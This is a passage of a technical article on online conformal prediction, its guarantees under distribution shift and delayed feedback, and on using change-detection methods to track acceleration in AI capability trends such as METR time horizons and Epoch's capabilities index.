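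The problem is common in practice. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited forecasts for Alzheimer's disease and found that a conformal method aimed at overall coverage covered too few outcomes in 44% of high-risk subgroups. A method that conditions on the subgroup fixed this, but its intervals for rare clinical subgroups were 1.68 times as wide as those from pooled calibration. The paper's own method reached the same coverage with intervals up to 35% narrower, so some of the extra width was avoidable.

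### The cost of tight control

Gui and colleagues prove that holding average coverage closer to the target makes the intervals worse beyond a certain point, even when the distribution never shifts.

Let the excess be the number of misses minus αT after T forecasts. Their constraint requires that for every T and any sequence of outcomes

|excess| ≤ κT^(1−β)

which is the same as keeping average coverage within κT^(−β) of the target. With β = 0 and κ = 1 this is no constraint at all. With β = 1 the excess can never pass a fixed number of misses, which is the kind of guarantee that quantile tracking with a constant step provides.

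They compare each method with an ideal interval, which someone who knew the true distribution could issue and which has exactly a 90% chance of containing each outcome. The disagreement is the number of days on which one of the two intervals contains the outcome and the other doesn't. For independent outcomes from one unchanging distribution, the smallest disagreement that any method satisfying the constraint can guarantee is of order

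T^max(1/2, β)

The first part of this, √T, comes from having to learn the distribution. The true miss rate of a half-width estimated from t outcomes is typically off by about 0.24/√t. Over 10,000 days this adds up to about 48 days of disagreement, and no method can improve on the √T growth.

The second part comes from the ideal interval itself. Its misses are independent, so by chance their total strays from the target by a standard deviation of 0.3√T. The table compares this with the excess allowed when κ = 1:

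| Forecasts | Standard deviation of the ideal interval's misses | Allowed, β = 0.3 | Allowed, β = 0.5 | Allowed, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 126 | 32 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 631 | 100 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 15,849 | 1,000 | 63 |

The ideal interval almost never breaks the constraint when β = 0.3 but routinely breaks it when β = 0.7, so in the second case a method that satisfies the constraint has to depart from the ideal repeatedly. The excess behaves like a random walk between two walls whose distance apart is of order T^(1−β). Such a walk hits a wall at a rate inversely proportional to that distance, so the method needs about T/T^(1−β) = T^β corrections over T days.

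Keeping the excess from ever passing 5 misses in either direction requires drastic corrections. Even a forecaster who issued the ideal interval whenever this limit allowed it would have to issue an infinite interval on nearly 5% of days and an empty one on about one day in 190. Over 10,000 days, these corrections would change about 95 outcomes from misses to hits or from hits to misses.

Gui and colleagues also give a method that achieves the best possible rate, truncated split conformal prediction. It computes the ordinary split conformal interval from all past errors and then checks the running excess:

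- If a miss today would push the excess above the upper limit, it issues an infinite interval.
- If a hit would push the excess below the lower limit, it issues an empty interval.
- Otherwise, it issues the split conformal interval unchanged.

For β below 1/2, the expected number of days on which truncation changes the result stays below a fixed limit however long the method runs, so the guarantee for arbitrary outcomes adds almost no loss. In 500 simulated runs of 250,000 steps each, truncation added almost no loss at β = 0.3. At β = 0.7, the added loss grew roughly as T^0.7, as predicted.

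However, this optimality applies only while nothing changes. Suppose the warehouse's jump comes after 1,000 stable days, with β = κ = 1/2. The limit on the excess is then about 16 misses. Because split conformal prediction ranks new errors together with 1,000 old ones, its half-width hardly changes, and the excess reaches the limit after about 100 days. The method must then issue an infinite interval on about three days in five until enough new errors accumulate. The average stays within its limits, but the infinite intervals are useless for planning. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep intervals informative when the distribution drifts.

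### Steps that shrink over time

A gentler way to avoid overcorrection is to shrink the step size of quantile tracking over time. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that with a constant step, the interval's true coverage returns to both 0% and 100% infinitely often, even if outcomes are independent and their distribution never changes. The proof relies on a long run of unusual outcomes, which is certain to happen eventually. With errors of at most 5 and a step of 0.1, that run is 56 outcomes long, so the warehouse would never see it. But the half-width also keeps moving by smaller amounts after every outcome, and this affects every user.

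With a step of η_t on day t, never larger than the day before, the miss rate over T days is within

(B + η₁) / (η_T T)

of the target, where B is the largest possible error. If the steps also shrink fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite, but slowly enough for their own sum to be infinite, the half-width converges to the ideal one when the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. Steps of t^(−0.6) satisfy both conditions. The price is a weaker bound. With B = 5, it is 0.38 after 1,000 days and 0.15 after 10,000, compared with 0.05 and 0.005 for a constant step of 0.1.

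Shrinking steps also slow the response to a late shift. After the warehouse's jump, the half-width must grow by about 0.64. On day 100 the step is 0.063, so this takes about 10 misses beyond the target. If the jump came on day 1,000, it would take at least 41 such misses, and on day 10,000, at least 162.

Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow the analyst to reset the step to a larger value after a suspected shift. With N resets, their general theorem limits the gap to

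(2N + 1)(B + η_max) / (η_min T)

where η_max and η_min are the largest and smallest steps used. The paper prints 2N in place of 2N + 1, which would make the bound zero without any resets. Since each reset weakens the bound, false alarms have a cost here too, but the guarantee survives as long as resets are rare and the steps do not become too small.

In an experiment on electricity demand in New South Wales, Angelopoulos and colleagues compared steps of t^(−0.6) with a constant step of 0.05, which was large because demand was scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They used every second observation to run the methods and the rest to estimate the true coverage of each interval. The true coverage was much steadier with the shrinking steps. But coverage averaged over the last 1,000 outcomes was steadier with the constant step, so an analyst who looked only at this average would have chosen the worse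 method. The average was steadier because, after a chance run of misses, the constant step made the interval wide enough to be certain to contain the next outcome.

With shrinking steps, the total disagreement grows faster than the optimal rate of √T. Gui and colleagues show that the half-width fluctuates around the ideal by about √η_t. If the steps η_t are proportional to t^(−(1−β)), the total disagreement grows as T^((1+β)/2), which exceeds √T for every β between 0 and 1. For example, steps proportional to t^(−0.6) give β = 0.4 and growth of T^0.7. But after a shift, a tracker with shrinking steps widens its interval gradually, whereas the truncated method switches between an outdated interval and an infinite one.

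### When outcomes arrive late

If the warehouse forecasts a week ahead, the first seven errors after the jump occur before feedback on the new demand can affect any forecast. Their biases total 7,000 orders, which no feedback rule can reduce.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a version of ACI for forecasts made τ days ahead, where τ = 1 is the ordinary case:

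α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

With τ = 7, the level for day 8 depends only on the level and outcome of day 1, the level for day 9 only on those of day 2, and so on. The rule is therefore seven separate copies of ordinary ACI that take turns, and the one for Mondays never learns from a miss on a Tuesday. Each copy satisfies the usual bound over its own days. If all of them start at α₁, adding up the bounds limits the gap between the average miss rate and the target to

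τ[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γT)

which is τ times the bound for ordinary ACI. With γ = 0.005 and α₁ = 0.1, it is 1.27 after 1,000 days, compared with 0.18 without the delay. After the warehouse's jump, each copy needs about 16 misses beyond the target to adjust, so the seven together need about 109.

El Halabi and Brandt also extend Gibbs and Candès's formula for the best step size in a changing environment, so that it depends on how much the ideal level changes over τ days instead of one. If the warehouse's demand switched levels every 1,000 days on average, the recommended γ would rise from about 0.012 to 0.033 for week-ahead forecasts, because each copy has to make up for a week of possible change at every update.

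How much a delay matters depends on how long past errors stay informative. El Halabi and Brandt measure this with the delay-to-memory ratio

r = τ/L

where L is the time that dependence between errors takes to fall to 37% of its initial strength. If each error has a correlation of φ with the one before, L = −1/log φ. With φ = 0.8 and a week's delay, L is 4.5 days and r is 1.6, which leaves a correlation of 0.21 between the latest known error and the one to be covered.

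They simulated errors with different kinds and degrees of dependence, at delays from 1 to 40 steps, and chose the step size with the lowest, and so best, interval score in each case. They then checked whether series with different memories had similar scores at the same r. Using r instead of the raw delay reduced the scatter between series by 79% when the errors themselves were autocorrelated, by 46% when only their variance was, and by only 9% to 27% when the process switched at random between two regimes.

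For autocorrelated errors, the benefit of feedback mostly disappeared once r passed 1. With φ = 0.99 and no extra delay, the interval score was about 2.3, compared with 4.15 for independent errors of the same variance. However, coverage fell to between 83% and 86%, so part of that gain came from intervals that were too narrow. For independent errors, the delay made no difference, and a large step worsened the score by about 7%.

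The ratio doesn't apply to a single abrupt jump, which has no recurring pattern whose memory could be measured. In simulated jumps of four standard deviations, longer delays made coverage fall further but didn't consistently lengthen the recovery, which took 102 steps with no extra delay, 131 at a delay of 5 and 114 at a delay of 40. These durations are hard to interpret because El Halabi and Brandt chose the step size for each delay with hindsight and averaged coverage over the last 100 outcomes, so even a short burst of misses keeps the average low for about 100 steps.

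### Late feedback and oscillation

Keeping separate copies wastes information, so an analyst might prefer one shared correction that every late error updates. This can make the forecasts oscillate. Let b_t be the remaining bias on day t, and suppose each update removes a fraction g of the bias from d days earlier:

b_{t+1} = b_t − g·b_{t−d}

With immediate feedback, d is 0, and for forecasts made a week ahead it is 6. If d = 1 and g = 1, a jump of 1 produces a bias of 1 on the first day and again on the second, because no feedback has arrived yet. The bias then cycles through 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 forever, because the rule keeps correcting a bias that it has already removed.

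To find the limit in general, look for a steady oscillation in which b_t is proportional to λᵗ, where λ = e^(iω) is a complex number of size 1. Substituting this into the update gives λᵈ(1 − λ) = g. The size of the left side is 2 sin(ω/2), and the left side is a positive real number only if (2d + 1)ω/2 equals π/2, up to whole turns. The slowest such oscillation has ω = π/(2d + 1), so the bias dies out only if g is positive and

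g < 2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

The limit is 2 for immediate feedback, 1 for d = 1 and about 0.28 for d = 5. *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) gives the same limit in cosine form and credits it to earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis. *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) derives the sine form for a different problem, training neural networks with out-of-date gradients. In its linear regression test, training began to diverge at step sizes inversely proportional to the delay, as the formula predicts for long delays.

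For week-ahead forecasts the limit is 0.24, so the gain of 0.3 that worked well for next-day forecasts is unstable. After the jump on day 100, the bias stays at 1 for a week, swings to about −1.5 by day 116 and almost +2 by day 128, and continues to swing more widely after that. Even below the limit, the bias overshoots zero unless g is at most dᵈ/(d + 1)^(d+1), which is 0.057 for d = 6. As with immediate feedback, the biases add up to 1/g, so at g = 0.057 the jump causes about 17,600 unplanned orders, compared with 3,300 for next-day forecasts.

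*A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) shows that such delayed updates are no better than a trivial method that takes one step and then waits for its result before taking the next. But the warehouse can do better because it knows the original forecast. When a late outcome arrives, the analyst can work out what the error would have been with today's correction and update on that instead:

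θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η(e_{t−d} − θ_t)

Here e_{t−d} is the error of the original forecast, as in the ordinary rule. The correction is now a smoothed average of known errors and cannot oscillate at any η up to 1. With η = 0.3, the bias stays at 1 for the first seven days and then shrinks by 30% a day. The total is about 9,300 unplanned orders, of which 7,000 were unavoidable. The guarantee on average bias still holds, with a small addition, because every error enters the sum d days later.

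The same method works less well for intervals. Checking each late outcome against today's half-width also keeps the rule from correcting the same shortfall twice, but the guarantee then covers whether past outcomes would have fallen within today's half-width, not whether they fell inside the intervals the warehouse issued. For average bias, the two totals differ only at the ends of the record, but for hits and misses they can differ every day.

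## Applying change detection to forecasts of AI progress

The warehouse gets a new forecast error every day, but someone who forecasts AI progress may get only half a dozen a year. Forecasters usually plot a measure of capability against the release dates of the leading models, fit a straight line and extend it. Each new leading model then provides one error, once someone has tested it.

Durmusoglu (2018), in *Updating technology forecasting models using statistical control charts*, fitted a time-series model to counts of television patents and monitored its forecasts with control limits set from its errors. Counts for 2012 exceeded the upper limit, which Durmusoglu linked to the emergence of LCD televisions. LCD sets had been outselling tube televisions for several years by then, so the chart detected the change well after it was visible in sales.

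### How fast task lengths double

The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve of success rate against task length. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters plot the logarithm of the horizon, which rises in a straight line when the doubling time is constant.

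In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but had only six models to go on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released on 29 January, repeated the estimates with 228 tasks instead of 170:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
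| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new figure for the whole period reuses the old estimates for the three earliest models. Both columns show faster growth in recent years, but changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The two confidence intervals for that period, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap considerably.

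The speed-up looked smaller while it was happening. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and described progress as somewhat faster than before, but not much.

### Epoch AI's test for a break

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To look for a change in the growth rate, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest score yet when released. It compared the fit of a single straight line with that of two lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons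 found a break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards.

The evidence for the break is fairly good but not overwhelming. Epoch used two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the break in the original data, and in 2,000 resampled datasets AIC favoured it 90% of the time and BIC about 80%. Without AIC's penalty, the break improves the log-likelihood by 4.6 units. That is less than the 5 units at which the warehouse's CUSUM raises an alarm, even though Epoch could choose the date and size of the break with hindsight. Epoch also did not compare the break with smooth exponential growth in the index, which would have no break date.

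A second speed-up may have followed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

| Series | Date of change | Reported | Gap |
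|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | April 2024 | December 2025 | 20 months |
| METR's horizons, tested by Epoch | October 2024 | December 2025 | 14 months |
| Anthropic's version of the index | October 2025 | November 2026 | 13 months |

The December date is approximate. Epoch's data run to 17 December 2025, and the news site Aigazine had covered the result within about a week. The start of the first gap is also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the delay could be anything from 16 to 33 months. Part of the delay was the time before anyone ran the test. METR voiced a tentative suspicion in March 2025, only five months after the break in its own series, but gave no false-alarm rate.

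### The delay in an illustrative example

Suppose that the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, that a new leading model appears every 2 months, and that horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. These numbers are invented, though not far from the real ones. The forecaster keeps extending the old line, which falls behind by 2/4 − 2/7 = 0.21 doublings with each model. The table follows the CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) if every error equals its mean:

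| Model | Months since change | Mean error (doublings) | Mean error (standard deviations) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 1.43 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.07 | 1.79 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.29 | 2.14 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 6.6 |

The sum crosses the threshold at the seventh model, 14 months after the change, when horizons are 2.8 times as long as forecast. Noise would make some alarms earlier and others later.

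A threshold of 5 is probably too strict for this purpose, because it gives only one false alarm per 938 models on average, or one every 156 years. Lowering the threshold to 2.4 gives a false alarm about every ten years, and the threshold is then crossed earlier, at the fifth model (10 months).

The forecaster has to keep the old trend line fixed. If each forecast instead starts from the latest model and adds growth at the old rate, the mean error stays at 0.21 doublings, but the standard deviation of the errors rises to 0.85 because each error now includes noise from two models. The shift is then only 0.25 standard deviations, half the allowance, so the cumulative sum tends to fall. This is another case of forecast recovery, and the forecaster can keep underestimating growth for years without triggering an alarm.

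But when a frozen line was fitted to few models, an alarm may only mean that the original estimate was poor. Suppose the forecaster used twelve models and estimated a slope one standard error too low. The mean errors would then grow even if nothing had changed, and the sum would cross 5 at the eleventh new model, after 22 months.

### Is the break real?

Whether a test finds acceleration can depend on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Epoch's index, METR's horizons and a mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The fourth measure, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed none. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before the change, too little to detect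 a break reliably. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. They also cover many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

The choice of models seems to matter less for the 2024 break, since Epoch's conclusions held under four ways of selecting and spacing the data. It matters a lot for the possible break in October 2025, where the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other choices of analysis. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

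Another objection is that some of the apparent speed of AI progress in 2024 may come from METR's scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models went from about 6 minutes to 30 between February and October 2024, which is within this range. The scale cannot explain the record's later rise from 30 minutes to 289 by November 2025, a doubling every 121 days, because that rise was above the range.

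Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026), a re-analysis, found that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that no variation moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

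The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI associates the acceleration with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The mismatch may arise because the fit forces the two trend lines to meet. If scores jumped by about 3 points in September and also began to grow faster, the later line, extended backward, would cross the earlier one in April. In a later fit by Epoch AI that separates the two kinds of model, scores grow by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

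### Forecasts that were mostly too low

A forecaster who missed the break should have made a run of errors in one direction, and many did. In October 2026 Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts were also too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were large:

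| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Not all forecasts underestimated progress. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far, and the scenario *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. The errors are far from independent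 because the same few AI models caused most of them, so ten misses in one direction may be little more evidence of a break than two or three.

A tracking rule would have reduced these errors, but a rule that corrects only the intercept would not have eliminated them. In the invented example, a running intercept correction that moves 30% of the way to each new error reduces the bias at the seventh model from 1.5 doublings to 0.65. The bias then levels off at 0.21/0.3 = 0.71 doublings because the target keeps moving. For a forecast 16 months ahead, the wrong slope adds another 1.7 doublings of error, which the intercept correction does not reduce.

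The forecaster therefore has to correct the slope. If the old line and the break date are known, the standard error of the extra slope after n models, in doublings per model, is

0.6 / √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

The standard error of the estimated extra slope is 0.27 after two models and 0.16 after three. The true extra slope is 0.21, so a full correction improves the forecast on average from the third model, at 6 months, long before the CUSUM alarm. A partial correction does so from the first model. The best weight on the new trend, calculated as for a partial intercept correction, is 39% after two models, 64% after three, 88% after five and 95% after seven.

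Todd did something similar by judgement, often forecasting halfway between the two trends in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster one would last. By March, five models had set records on Epoch's index since the estimated break, which in the example would justify a weight of 88% on the faster trend. But the example rules out a return to the old trend and assumes the forecaster knows when the break happened, which nobody knew then. A weight of half was defensible at the time, though it proved too cautious.

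A rule that used only official outcomes could not have detected errors in the 2026 forecasts until the year was over. Interim scores made it possible to detect one sooner. The FrontierMath score was 40% at the end of 2025, already above Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. Todd had corrected for the faster trend by then and reports making better forecasts since.

Ajeya Cotra's experience suggests that the correction may need repeating. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a record 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the 20 hours or less that the old trend implied. By March, this forecast already looked much too low to Cotra, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026).

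### When the benchmark runs out

The 95% confidence interval for those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a width of 3.6 doublings, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. This problem is called saturation. When the best models pass nearly all the tasks, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a very strong model from a slightly stronger one. In the example, the new trend needs nine months to get one doubling ahead of the old one, so measurements this noisy would hide the change for a long time.

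In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An analyst who recorded every longer horizon as 16 hours would create a false slowdown. The old trend would keep doubling every seven months while the recorded values stayed at 16 hours, and a chart designed to detect falls below the trend would eventually raise an alarm. Recording such a result as "at least 16 hours" is better. This rules out a slowdown that would put the horizon below 16 hours, but gives little evidence about how much faster progress has become.

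Saturation also makes small decisions about the analysis matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. A 20% reduction is about 0.3 doublings, or half the standard deviation in the example. Because the correction is larger for newer models, it resembles a change in slope.

Replacing the tasks restores the benchmark's range but makes scores from before and after the change not directly comparable. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. These are shifts of +0.6 and −1.2 doublings, although the models had not changed. A CUSUM run across the replacement without adjustment would count such shifts as forecast errors. There is also no single correct way to extend the tasks. METR (2026) pointed out that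 all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration, so different reasonable choices of longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

Results can also be late or missing. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to test a model, and the results sometimes take much longer to appear. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, came out on 18 November 2025, and METR added it on 3 February 2026. METR skips some models altogether. If the strongest models are the hardest to measure, results that would show an acceleration are more likely to be missing. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

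The best protection is to run the same models on the old and new tasks. If METR does this, an analyst can recompute the old trend and its errors on the new scale, then restart the chart from there. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models in January, enough to compare trends since 2023 but not before. Epoch's index has similar overlap built in, because it uses the benchmarks that models share to place them on one scale. But old scores can change whenever Epoch refits the index, so a forecaster should save the values that were available when making each forecast.
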